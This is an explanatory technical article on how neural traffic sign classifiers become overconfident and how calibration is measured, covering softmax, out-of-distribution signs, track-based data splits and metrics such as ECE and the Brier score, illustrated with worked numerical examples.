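# Overconfidence of neural classifiers and its measurement in traffic sign recognition

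## How a traffic sign classifier states its confidence, and what counts as overconfidence

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance function that finds and interprets road signs in a car's camera images. One of its main uses is intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which tells drivers the speed limit and warns them when they exceed it. A classifier, now usually a neural network, decides whether a sign says "30" or "80". It takes a small image of one sign and returns a class and a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1. Other software in the car uses the confidence to decide how much weight to give the answer. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the reliability of its answers justifies.

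People use "overconfidence" for at least three different faults, and each needs its own measurement. Knowing how the classifier produces its confidence score and how that score is used helps to tell them apart.

### From the camera to the displayed limit

We can follow one speed limit sign from the roadside through a car's recognition system. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) describe a complete system of this kind, which they trained on night-time images of Indian roads and run on a small embedded computer.

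A detector searches the camera image for anything that looks like a sign and draws a box around it, without deciding which sign it is. The software discards boxes smaller than 15 by 15 pixels, widens the others by a fifth of their size on every side, and cuts them out and rescales them to make images called crops. The classifier, in this case ResNet-50 (a standard image network with 50 layers), assigns each crop to one of 41 classes. Meanwhile, a tracker links the boxes in successive frames so that all the images of one physical sign form a single series, or track.

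The last stage combines the frames by keeping the five most recent answers for each track and picking the most frequent class. If that class has at least three of the five votes and their mean confidence exceeds 0.60, the software locks it and keeps the same output in later frames. A different class can replace it only with three votes and a mean confidence more than 0.05 higher.

A production car often compares the classifier's result with the speed limit stored in a digital map before it shows the limit or adjusts its speed. Maps go out of date and roadworks change limits overnight, so the designer needs a rule for disagreements, and the classifier's confidence is an obvious basis for it. That confidence applies only to one cropped image, because the classifier receives neither the map nor the rest of the scene.

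### Logits and softmax

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set of logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. For K classes with logits z(1) to z(K), the value for class k is

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

and the confidence is the largest of these values. This is the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, and most work on the subject follows it.

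Suppose a classifier has only three classes, and a crop gives logits of 4 for "30", 2 for "80" and 0 for "stop". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the answer is "30" with confidence 0.867. Doubling all the logits to 8, 4 and 0 leaves the ranking and the answer unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.982. If the logits doubled on every image, the classifier would be right just as often but would report higher confidence each time. Temperature scaling, a common correction, uses this effect by dividing all logits by one number fitted on held-out data.

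Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the next crop shows a tram warning, for which this classifier has no class, and the three logits are low, at −3, −5 and −7. The gaps are the same as in the first example, so softmax again returns 0.867 for "30", even though the crop matches that class only weakly.

*Classification-Reconstruction Learning* states what is missing in the notation of probability. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) defines the softmax output as the probability of class k given the image and given that the image belongs to one of the known classes. To get the probability that the crop really shows a "30", one has to multiply by the probability that it shows any known class at all:

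P(class k) = p(k) × P(some known class)

If only half of all crops like this one showed a known class, the 0.867 would fall to 0.43. An ordinary classifier does not estimate the probability that a crop shows a known class, so anyone who reads its confidence as the probability of a correct answer is assuming that this probability is 1. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, calls this the closed-world assumption and blames it for overconfident errors on outliers and new categories.

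Other output layers avoid the constraint. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) uses a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so the network can reject each class independently. The sigmoid, the usual function for such outputs, converts logits of −3, −5 and −7 to 0.047, 0.007 and 0.001, so no class comes close to being accepted. These figures only illustrate how the two functions differ, because a network trained this way would produce different logits.

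### Inputs unlike the training data

The tram warning is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, an image unlike the training data. An in-distribution input shows a known class under conditions that the training data covers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists, which may classify a deer as a car with high confidence.

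Softmax can assign low confidence to such inputs. Its outputs must sum to 1, but they could be spread evenly, which would give each of 43 classes 0.023. Researchers disagree about how often real networks come close to that. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, reported that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce uniformly low probabilities. They concluded that a confidence threshold rejects uncertain images, which is different from rejecting unknown ones. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports more favourable results. Its experiments used softmax confidence to separate OOD images from familiar ones and obtained scores between 75% and 99%, depending on the dataset and network, although softmax has no obvious mechanism for the task.

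These findings are compatible, because the confidence for an OOD image can be lower than for most familiar images and still be far too high. If known signs typically score 0.99 and unknown ones 0.95, a test that only compares the scores of two images will usually rank them correctly, but a car that accepts everything above 0.90 will accept both. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) had already reported that the probabilities differed enough to detect OOD images but were a poor direct measure of confidence.

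### Uncertainty in the image and uncertainty from missing data

Low confidence can come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and the confidence value alone does not show which. Uncertainty is aleatoric when the image does not contain the answer. For example, a speed limit sign may be so far away that its crop is only 20 pixels wide, and a 3 and an 8 look like the same grey smudge. Even the best possible classifier would then have to divide its probability between "30" and "80". Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data or knowledge, as with a sign class that is missing from the training set. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023) explain the difference with a biased die in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*. No model, however good, can predict the next throw for certain, but more throws will reveal the bias.

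*Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021) plotted the error rate for each position in series of 30 frames of the same sign. The early frames, where the sign is small and lacks detail, had more errors. Waiting until the car is closer therefore helps against blur and distance, but it does little for a sign class missing from the training data, since the last frame is only a sharper picture of something the classifier has no class for. According to Meding and colleagues, more frames reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and more models reduce epistemic uncertainty.

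A single softmax output mixes both kinds of uncertainty into one number. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019), which also uses traffic signs as its example, divides uncertainty further, into how well the model fits, how good the input data is, and whether the system is operating within its intended scope. The "wrapper" is a separate model that estimates the classifier's uncertainty from outside.

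### Three senses of overconfidence

Write c(i) for the confidence of answer i, and let a(i) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

*Average overconfidence* is a property of a set of n answers. It exists when the signed gap is positive:

signed gap = [c(1) + … + c(n)]/n − [a(1) + … + a(n)]/n

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Guo and colleagues made overconfidence widely known in 2017 by comparing two networks on a standard set of images of 100 kinds of object. A small network of 1990s design had a mean confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had a mean confidence well above its accuracy. By their definition, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, a share p of the answers given with confidence p are right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten answers at 0.7.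 The model is calibrated at that level if seven are right, but not if only four are right, which gives a signed gap of +0.3 for those ten. A set of answers can have a gap of zero and still be badly calibrated, because excess confidence in one group can cancel a shortage in another. The expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation by averaging absolute differences over groups of answers with similar confidence.

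*A confident error* is a single event in which a(i) = 0 and c(i) ≥ t, where the evaluator chooses the threshold t, say 0.9. Meding and colleagues have this sense in mind when they describe a model that mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign on a motorway and still outputs a high confidence. One such error does not show that the classifier's confidence is too high in general. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gives 10,000 answers at 0.99 will get about 100 of them wrong. Whether the car can tolerate that many errors depends on the car, not on the classifier's calibration.

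*OOD overconfidence* occurs when the image belongs to none of the K known classes and c(i) ≥ t. Every answer to such an image is wrong, so accuracy over a set of them is zero and the signed gap equals the mean confidence. The gap cannot reach zero, because the largest of K softmax values is at least 1/K. The realistic aim is a confidence low enough for later software to discard the answer.

Mishra and colleagues distinguish known signs in non-standard shapes, materials or lettering from signs whose class is absent from the training set. A speed limit sign in odd lettering still has a right answer, so accuracy and the signed gap between confidence and accuracy keep their usual meaning. Their out-of-distribution (OOD) video contains both kinds of sign, and the system's classification accuracy on it was 37.05%, against 75.33% on a video of dense city traffic. Interpreting the lower figure requires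 knowing how much of the loss comes from each kind, because more training images may reduce errors on known signs, while signs from absent classes require a way to reject the input.

The following three imaginary classifiers show that a classifier can be overconfident in one sense but not in another. Each gets 1,000 images of known signs and 100 of unknown ones, and t is 0.9.

| Classifier | Mean confidence, known signs | Accuracy, known signs | Signed gap | Wrong answers at 0.9 or more, known signs | Confidence on each unknown sign |
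|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.78 | +0.07 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

Classifier A gives each of the 1,000 known signs a confidence of 0.95 and gets 950 right, so it is calibrated but makes 50 confident errors. Classifier B gives each known sign a confidence of 0.85, which is higher than its accuracy of 0.78, but it makes no confident errors because 0.85 is below the threshold. Classifier C gives 800 known signs a confidence that rounds to 1.00 and gets them all right, and gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.60 and gets 120 right. It is calibrated on known signs and makes no confident errors on them, but it accepts all 100 unknown signs with a confidence of 0.95.

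The problem in C is hard to detect when testing on a realistic mixture of known and unknown signs. If 10 of 1,010 images show unknown signs, mean confidence over the mixture is 0.920 and accuracy is 0.911. The signed gap is about 0.009, which looks excellent even though the classifier accepted all ten unknown signs.

Measurements on real signs tentatively suggest the same pattern. Meding and colleagues report an ECE of only 0.21% for a single network judging single frames of known signs, after temperature scaling. They remark that, on signs outside the listed classes, the single-frame model adjusted its uncertainty only to a limited extent, whereas groups of five or ten networks adjusted theirs substantially. This remark is limited evidence because they plot versions with and without temperature scaling and do not say which it describes.

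A classifier can also be well calibrated in one sense and still be useless. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that always predicts the majority class, with that class's frequency as its confidence. On a route where 70% of the signs are "30", it would label every sign "30" with a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE would be zero, although it doesn't distinguish between signs.

### Why signs are a hard case

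Road signs are deliberately designed from a small set of visual elements. Many classes share a shape and colours and differ only in a detail that changes the meaning, such as one digit on a speed limit sign. Designs also vary between countries. For example, speed limit signs have a yellow background in Sweden and a white one in Germany. Some signs, such as those for pedestrian crossings, are very common, while others, such as polar bear warnings, are very rare.

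One of the two public datasets that recur in the measurements is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes. Its training part contains 39,209 images, but they come from 1,307 tracks of about 30 images each, so there are far fewer separate signs than images. GTSRB doesn't record weather or other circumstances, so *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) had to add rain, darkness, haze, dirt, motion blur and other defects to the images artificially to study their effect.

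The Zenseact Open Dataset (ZOD), from a driving software company, is newer and broader. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) describes 100,000 camera frames from 14 European countries, with 446,000 labelled signs in 156 classes. ZOD also has a "not listed" category for signs that fit none of the classes, such as destination boards and rare special signs, which makes it a convenient source of OOD images. The 156 classes do not cover every sign, and Alibeigi and colleagues mention that the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset has 313 classes from around the world.

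Their own baseline classifier was 93.4% accurate on the ten most common classes and 65.4% accurate on the ten least common, after they excluded every class with fewer than ten signs in the validation set. Average accuracy over all signs hides most of this difference because common signs dominate the average, and the same is true of the signed gap. If a classifier with these accuracies gives rare and common signs the same confidence, say 0.93, its confidence is about right on the common signs and some 28 points too high on the rare ones, but the rare signs barely change the overall gap.

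### How a confident error reaches the driver

Software that uses the classifier's output can respond to uncertainty only if the classifier reports it. Guo and colleagues write that in obstacle detection, the car should rely more on its other sensors when the network is not confident. Nitsch and colleagues want out-of-distribution inputs to trigger a safe fallback mode, and point out that high softmax confidence hides the failures that should trigger it. As a fallback for a speed limit, the system might keep the map's value, wait for more frames or show no limit.

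Mishra and colleagues publish examples in which the confidence alone determines whether the system locks a label. Their system classified two unfamiliar directional boards as "direction" with confidences of 0.52 and 0.50. Such a label can appear on the display temporarily, but its confidence is below the 0.60 needed for locking. The system also classified a large decorative blue board with white text, which was not a traffic sign, as "direction", with a confidence of 0.89. After three such frames, the software locks the label. It then ignores "unknown" results for the same board, and as long as the mean confidence stays at 0.89, only a rival class with a mean above 0.94 can replace the wrong label. Mishra and colleagues call high-confidence misclassification of unknown signs the dominant failure in their OOD test, but a handful of example frames cannot show how frequent it is.

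A wrong "direction" label does little harm by itself. A wrong speed limit label gives the driver the wrong limit and warnings at the wrong speed, and a car that controls its own speed may brake or accelerate to match. The voting stage, meant to stop uncertain answers from flickering, then keeps the error in place.

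## Measuring overconfidence on signs the classifier was trained on

When every test image shows a known sign, each answer is either right or wrong, so the evaluator can measure overconfidence by comparing the classifier's confidence in its answers with how often they are right. The evaluator splits the images, records the answers, groups them by confidence, draws a reliability diagram, and computes the metrics with an interval for each. The example throughout is a hypothetical test of 1,000 crops.

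### Splitting the images and recording the answers

An evaluation needs three separate sets of images. The evaluator trains the network on the training set, fits corrections such as temperature scaling on the calibration set, and uses the test set only to measure overconfidence. With traffic signs, the evaluator has to assign whole tracks (series of images of the same physical sign) to these sets, not single images.

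GTSRB's training images come in tracks of 30, and neighbouring frames in a track are almost identical. If a script randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and the rest to testing, the probability that none of a test image's 29 companions ends up in the training set is 0.2 to the power of 29, which is practically zero. The network will therefore have trained on every physical sign in the test set, in the same light and against the same background. Its accuracy will be higher than on new signs, so its high confidence will look justified.

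Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, who developed the uncertainty wrapper, split their data by track. For *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, they assigned 522 GTSRB tracks to training, 392 to calibration and 392 to testing. They added artificial rain, dirt and blur only after the split, so that no altered copy of a test sign could end up in the training set. They did not use GTSRB's official test set because its images do not come in tracks. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) likewise split simulated drives past pedestrians so that no recorded sequence was in both the calibration and the evaluation set.

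For each test crop, the evaluator should store the track, the true class, the predicted class and the full list of class probabilities. Most metrics require only the confidence and whether the prediction was correct, but per-class results, confidence intervals and the negative log-likelihood require the other data.

### The reliability diagram

The evaluator then sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. For each bin b, the evaluator computes the mean confidence, conf(b), and the share of correct answers, acc(b). A reliability diagram plots acc(b) against conf(b). Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

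*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point at the bin's mean confidence. Some diagrams use the middle of the bin instead, which misleads when most answers fall near one end of the bin. If the answers between 0.9 and 1.0 have a mean confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.98, the classifier is overconfident there. A point drawn at the middle of the bin, 0.95, would lie above the diagonal and suggest underconfidence.

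The 1,000 crops fall into three groups:

| Group | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Errors implied by the confidence | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 900 | 0.99 | 882 | 0.98 | +0.01 | 9 | 18 |
| Middle | 80 | 0.80 | 56 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 16 | 24 |
| Bottom | 20 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.965 | 950 | 0.95 | +0.015 | 35 | 50 |

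In a reliability diagram, the middle group would stand out, while the top group would lie almost on the diagonal. Yet the top group has twice as many errors as its confidence implies, and those errors are the most likely to pass a confidence threshold. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram also doesn't show how many answers each point represents. Here one point represents 900 answers and another only 20, so the diagram needs the counts printed beside the points or a histogram underneath.

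### Metrics computed from the groups

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers n(b) in each group:

ECE = sum over groups of [n(b)/n] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

In the example, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.019. Because the formula uses absolute values, the bottom group raises the ECE even though its confidence is too low. A classifier that was underconfident in every group could also have an ECE of 0.019.

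The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction of the error. Here it is 0.965 − 0.950 = 0.015, so the classifier makes 15 more errors per 1,000 answers than its confidence implies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this measure of overconfidence from psychology because ECE does not show direction. On one set of questions, the language models' mean reported confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. ECE alone would not distinguish this underconfidence from equally large overconfidence.

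*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a signed version of ECE, which omits the absolute value. Its weighted sum over the bins equals the signed gap for any choice of bins. Because overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel out, the signed version is best reported alongside the ordinary ECE. The two are nearly equal here, so almost all the miscalibration is overconfidence.

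Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, proposed the overconfidence error (OE) for applications in which confident mistakes do the most harm:

OE = sum over groups of [n(b)/n] × conf(b) × max(conf(b) − acc(b), 0)

Underconfident groups contribute nothing, and the factor conf(b) gives more weight to groups with high confidence. The top group contributes 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.00891 and the middle group 0.08 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.0064, so the OE is about 0.0153.

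The extra factor makes little difference for a sign classifier, since most of its confidences are close to 1. Without the factor, the overconfident groups would contribute 0.017. One weakness of the OE is that a classifier can reach zero by being underconfident everywhere. Thulasidasan and colleagues saw this tendency with mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. As they blended more strongly, the OE kept falling, while the ECE began to rise because the networks had become underconfident.

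Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group. In the example it is 0.10, the gap in both the middle group and the bottom group, which has only 20 answers. Small groups often determine this metric because their gaps can be large by chance.

None of these numbers shows that 18 of the 50 errors have a confidence of about 0.99. An ECE should therefore be reported together with the number of confident errors and the confidence threshold used to count them.

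### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two other metrics score each answer separately and need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. For a right answer with confidence 0.99, −ln(p) is 0.01. A wrong answer with the same confidence leaves at most 0.01 for the true class, so −ln(p) is at least 4.6. In the example, the 18 errors in the top group add at least 0.083 to the average, more than nine times as much as the 882 right answers in the same group. Because −ln(p) has no upper limit, one wrong label in the test set can dominate the result.

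The Brier score limits the penalty for any single answer. In the form that suits a confidence score, it is the mean of [c(i) − a(i)]², the squared difference between each answer's confidence and its result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so the penalty for one answer is at most 1. Some papers use a multi-class form, which adds up the squared differences for all classes and can reach 2, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

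Both metrics are proper scoring rules, so a classifier gets the best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. Pavlovic's majority-class model, whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.21.

A low Brier score can come from high accuracy, from confidences that separate right answers from wrong ones, or from good calibration. A standard decomposition separates these influences:

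Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

With A as the overall accuracy, the three terms are

variance = A × (1 − A)

resolution = sum over groups of [n(b)/n] × [acc(b) − A]²

unreliability = sum over groups of [n(b)/n] × [conf(b) − acc(b)]²

Variance depends only on how often the classifier is right. Resolution is high when some groups are much more accurate than others, which makes a confidence score useful. Unreliability resembles ECE but squares the gaps. The equation is exact if all answers in a group have the same confidence.

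If they do in the example, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, the resolution is 0.00826 and the unreliability is 0.00109. The Brier score is therefore 0.0403. Miscalibration accounts for less than 3% of that score, so two classifiers can have almost the same Brier score and very different calibration.

### The overconfident part of unreliability

The Fraunhofer researchers also separate out the part of unreliability that comes from underestimating the error rate, and report it as "overconfidence". It includes only the groups where conf(b) is greater than acc(b). In the example, the top group contributes 0.00009 and the middle group 0.0008, so overconfidence is 0.00089. The remaining 0.0002 of unreliability comes from the underconfident bottom group.

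*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* applies this measure to the error probabilities from uncertainty wrappers, not to softmax confidence. A wrapper that processed each GTSRB frame separately had a Brier score of 0.0661 and an unreliability of 0.00094, of which only 0.000007 was overconfidence. Overconfidence was this low because the wrapper sorts images by conditions such as rain and blur, and for each set of conditions it reports an upper limit on the error rate that should hold with 99.9% confidence. Its estimates therefore tend to overstate the chance of error.

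The choice of measure can change which method looks better. Two ways of combining frames in that experiment had Brier scores of 0.0490 and 0.0498. The overconfident part was 0.0056 for the first and 0.000039 for the second, so the method with the lower Brier score was far more overconfident.

The result depends heavily on how the evaluator forms the groups. Gerber and colleagues compared six ways of estimating when a pedestrian detector is wrong. A single decision tree had a Brier score of 0.122, and a random forest, which averages many trees, had 0.119. The overconfident part of the score was 0.0000007 for the tree and 0.059 for the forest. Gerber and colleagues concluded that this overconfidence makes the forest less attractive.

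That difference may be largely an artefact. In the table, two "soft" trees, whose estimates change gradually with the conditions, have almost the highest resolution possible but also the worst Brier scores. The smoother methods more likely give nearly every image its own value than separate right from wrong detections almost perfectly. Many groups then contain a single answer, so their accuracy is either 0 or 1, and every error in them counts as extreme overconfidence. Treating each of the 1,000 crops as its own group would raise the overconfident part from 0.0009 to 0.035 without any change in the classifier.

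Anyone who uses this measure should therefore first merge the answers into groups of reasonable size, and use the same grouping for every method compared.

### Attaching intervals

These numbers come from a sample of 1,000 crops and are especially uncertain for the small groups. If the crops were independent, the 95% intervals for accuracy, by Wilson's formula, would be 0.969 to 0.987 for the top group, 0.59 to 0.79 for the middle group and 0.39 to 0.78 for the bottom group. The confidences of 0.99 and 0.80 lie just outside their intervals, which is some evidence of overconfidence in both groups. The confidence of 0.50 lies well inside its interval, so the apparent underconfidence of the bottom group could easily be due to chance. The interval for the signed gap of 0.015 would be about 0.003 to 0.027.

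But crops from the same track are not independent, because a sticker on a sign or low sun behind it affects every frame. If the classifier got either all 30 crops of a track right or all 30 wrong, the 900 crops in the top group would be only as informative as 30 separate signs. The standard error of the accuracy would then be 0.026 instead of 0.005, and a gap of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

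The problem grows when researchers add altered copies of their images. The test set for *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers* has 329,280 images but only 392 tracks, because the Fraunhofer team made 28 versions of each track with different weather and defects. The network was 91.7% accurate on these images. The usual formula gives this figure a standard error of 0.05 percentage points if all images are treated as independent, and 1.4 points if only the tracks are. The actual standard error lies between the two, since a version with new weather adds some information but still shows the same sign.

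Resampling by track gives an interval for the metric without guesswork. The evaluator draws whole tracks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set, and computes the metric from all their images. After about 2,000 repetitions, the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. Lane describes this method, the bootstrap, for single data points; here the evaluator draws tracks instead of images. The method requires track labels, which GTSRB's official test set lacks.

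ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, because chance moves the accuracy of each group slightly above or below its confidence, and the absolute value counts both deviations as error. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) notes that this error disappears only as the number of samples in each group grows. With the group sizes and confidences of the example, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 0.007, more than a third of the measured 0.019.

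To estimate this baseline for a real test set, the evaluator can keep the confidences and simulate the results, marking an answer with confidence 0.8 as right with probability 0.8. Repeating this many times shows which values of ECE a calibrated classifier would reach by chance. The simple version treats crops as independent, so it understates the baseline for images from tracks. Lane warns that with enough data, every real classifier will fail the corresponding significance test. The size of the gap and its interval are more informative than the verdict "not calibrated".

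### How the choice of bins changes the result

In Pavlovic's example of nine answers, the ECE is 0.104 with five bins and 0.176 with ten. One answer has a confidence of exactly 0.70, and moving it from the bin below that edge to the bin above raises the ten-bin result to 0.236. Nine answers are an extreme case, but the choice of bins also affects ECE in large test sets, especially for accurate classifiers.

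A sign classifier with 99% accuracy gives nearly all its answers with a confidence above 0.9. With ten bins of equal width, these answers all fall into the same bin, where overconfidence in some can cancel out underconfidence in others. Suppose the top group in the example consists of 600 answers at a confidence of 0.999 with 15 errors and 300 answers at 0.972 with 3 errors. The 600 answers are overconfident by 0.024 and the 300 are underconfident by 0.018, but together they still have a mean confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.98. Splitting the group in two raises the ECE from 0.019 to 0.030 and shows that the answers with the highest confidence are less accurate than those just below them.

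Binning can push ECE below or above the true calibration error, which is why published statements about the direction of the bias seem to conflict. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) states that a fixed set of bins gives a lower bound on the calibration error, while *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) states that ECE tends to overestimate it. The lower bound applies to unlimited data, where the only effect of binning is to let opposite gaps cancel. With limited data, the chance deviations described above push the estimate up. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) mentions both effects. Wider bins increase the cancellation and reduce the noise, but the evaluator cannot tell from a single ECE which effect is larger.

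The usual remedy is to put the same number of answers in each bin. Ten bins of 100 would divide the top group in the example into nine parts. Pavlovic cites evidence that such bins have a lower bias than bins of equal width, and describes ECE-sweep, a variant that uses as many equal-count bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. However, chance adds more to the ECE when there are more bins. If the top group were perfectly calibrated, chance would add about 0.0024 with one bin and about 0.0066 with nine. A very accurate classifier can also be measured with bin edges at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, because the error rate implied by the confidence falls tenfold from each edge to the next.

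No single binning is best for every dataset, so the evaluator should fix one before looking at the results and then repeat the calculation with others. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) does this for classifiers of medical conditions. The number of bins changed the overall ECE moderately, but under every binning used, the error was much higher for patients with a condition than for those without it. A finding that holds under several binnings is more trustworthy than a small difference in ECE between two networks. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) add in *h-calibration* that an ECE of zero under one binning does not guarantee a small ECE under another. Developers who adjust a classifier until its ECE is low should therefore measure the result with bins they did not use for the adjustment.

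Berta and colleagues avoid bins altogether. For the confidence of a single answer, their method works as follows:

1. Divide the test answers into several parts, keeping the answers from one track together.
2. Set one part aside and use the others to fit a function that predicts, from the confidence, how often answers are right.
3. For each answer in the part set aside, check whether the function's value is below or above the confidence. If it is below, count c(i) − a(i). If it is above, count a(i) − c(i).
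4. Repeat this for every part and average all the counts.

Keeping tracks together in step 1 is an addition for sign data. If the function gives the right direction for every confidence, the expected estimate equals the true calibration error. Each wrong direction lowers the expected estimate, so on average, the estimate is no higher than the true error. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the estimate averages zero, while the binned ECE in the example averages 0.007.

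The method also divides the calibration error exactly into an overconfident and an underconfident part. If the table in the example gave the real rates, the true values would be 0.017 for the overconfident part and 0.002 for the underconfident part. Their sum is the ECE of 0.019 and their difference is the signed gap of 0.015, so both measures can be calculated from the two parts. In tests on data derived from real classifiers, with a known calibration error, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 methods for two-outcome problems such as right or wrong. Berta and colleagues did not test it on traffic signs, but it is a good candidate for a second measurement alongside ECE. Lane's review lists 82 calibration metrics, which is a reason to choose a few and describe their settings fully.

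### Rare classes and difficult conditions

Rare signs barely affect an average over all images, so the evaluator should compute the signed gap and the number of confident errors for each class. Images can be grouped by true class or by predicted class, and the two groupings measure different things. Suppose 20 of the crops show a "70" sign, and the classifier reads 8 of them as "30" with a confidence of 0.95. It also reads 300 real "30" signs correctly. Grouping by true class shows that the "70" signs have an accuracy of only 60%, while grouping by predicted class shows an error rate of 8 in 308, or 2.6%, for the "30" predictions, which looks harmless.

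A report should include results grouped by true class and by predicted class. Grouping by true class shows which signs are at risk. Grouping by predicted class shows how reliable a particular answer is, which matters in the car because the software has no access to the true class.

Results for rare classes are imprecise. If a classifier gets 12 of 20 crops right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 39% to 78%. If all 20 crops come from a single track, they show one physical sign and give almost no information about other signs of that class. More images of the same sign do not help, so the evaluator needs more physical signs or must report that the data are inconclusive.

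The literature also uses "class-wise calibration" for a slightly different comparison, between the probability that the classifier gives to a class on every image, whether or not that class is its answer, and how often the class is present. According to Lane, one advantage is that overestimates for one class cannot cancel underestimates for another. With 43 classes, however, most of these probabilities are correctly close to zero. They lower the average error, so a class-wise ECE can be tiny even when the confident answers for a rare class are badly wrong.

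ECE for the top answer also ignores how the classifier distributes probability among the other classes. Suppose it labels two crops "30" with a confidence of 0.6. If the other 0.4 goes to "80" for one crop and is spread over 20 warning signs for the other, the risks differ but both crops contribute equally to ECE. Lane recommends considering the full set of probabilities when a less likely outcome would have severe consequences.

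Overconfidence in one driving condition can cancel out underconfidence in another, as it can between classes. If the mean confidence is 0.95 both by day and by night, but the accuracy is 0.98 by day and 0.92 by night, a test set with equal numbers of both has a signed gap of zero. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" for finding such cases. It divides the images in each bin into two groups whose accuracies differ as much as possible. For traffic signs, crop size, light and country are obvious divisions to try first.

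### Ambiguous and wrong labels

Measured accuracy depends on the labels, and when annotators disagree about an image, most datasets keep the majority vote. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can conceal overconfidence. Suppose 70% of annotators read each of 100 blurred crops as "30" and the others read it as "80". The majority label is "30" for all 100 crops. A classifier that answers "30" with a confidence of 0.95 then has an accuracy of 100% and appears slightly underconfident. Measured against the annotators' individual votes, its accuracy is 70% and the signed gap is +0.25.

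Tao and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which one of three clusters had a 70/30 split. Temperature scaling, fitted to the majority labels, reduced the ECE against those labels, which is the standard measurement, from 3.25% to 1.11%. But it made the classifier more overconfident, and the ECE against the original split rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. They propose keeping the individual votes. One randomly chosen vote per image worked as well as the full distribution for fitting a correction on their benchmarks.

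A traffic sign has one correct class, even if nobody can read it in a distant frame. An annotator can often read the sign in the frame where it is closest and apply that label to the whole track. Blurred crops then have correct labels and belong in the test, because a classifier that answers "30" with a confidence of 0.7 on such crops should be right about 70% of the time. Annotators' votes on single crops are useful only where no readable frame exists. Even then, if 70% of annotators vote "30", the share of such signs that really are "30" may differ.

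Plainly wrong labels usually distort the result in the opposite direction, because they make confident correct answers count as errors. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) found that wrong labels affect calibration methods more than they affect network training, and proposed correcting for them by estimating how often each class is mislabelled. His experiments used medical images, but the same arithmetic applies to road signs.

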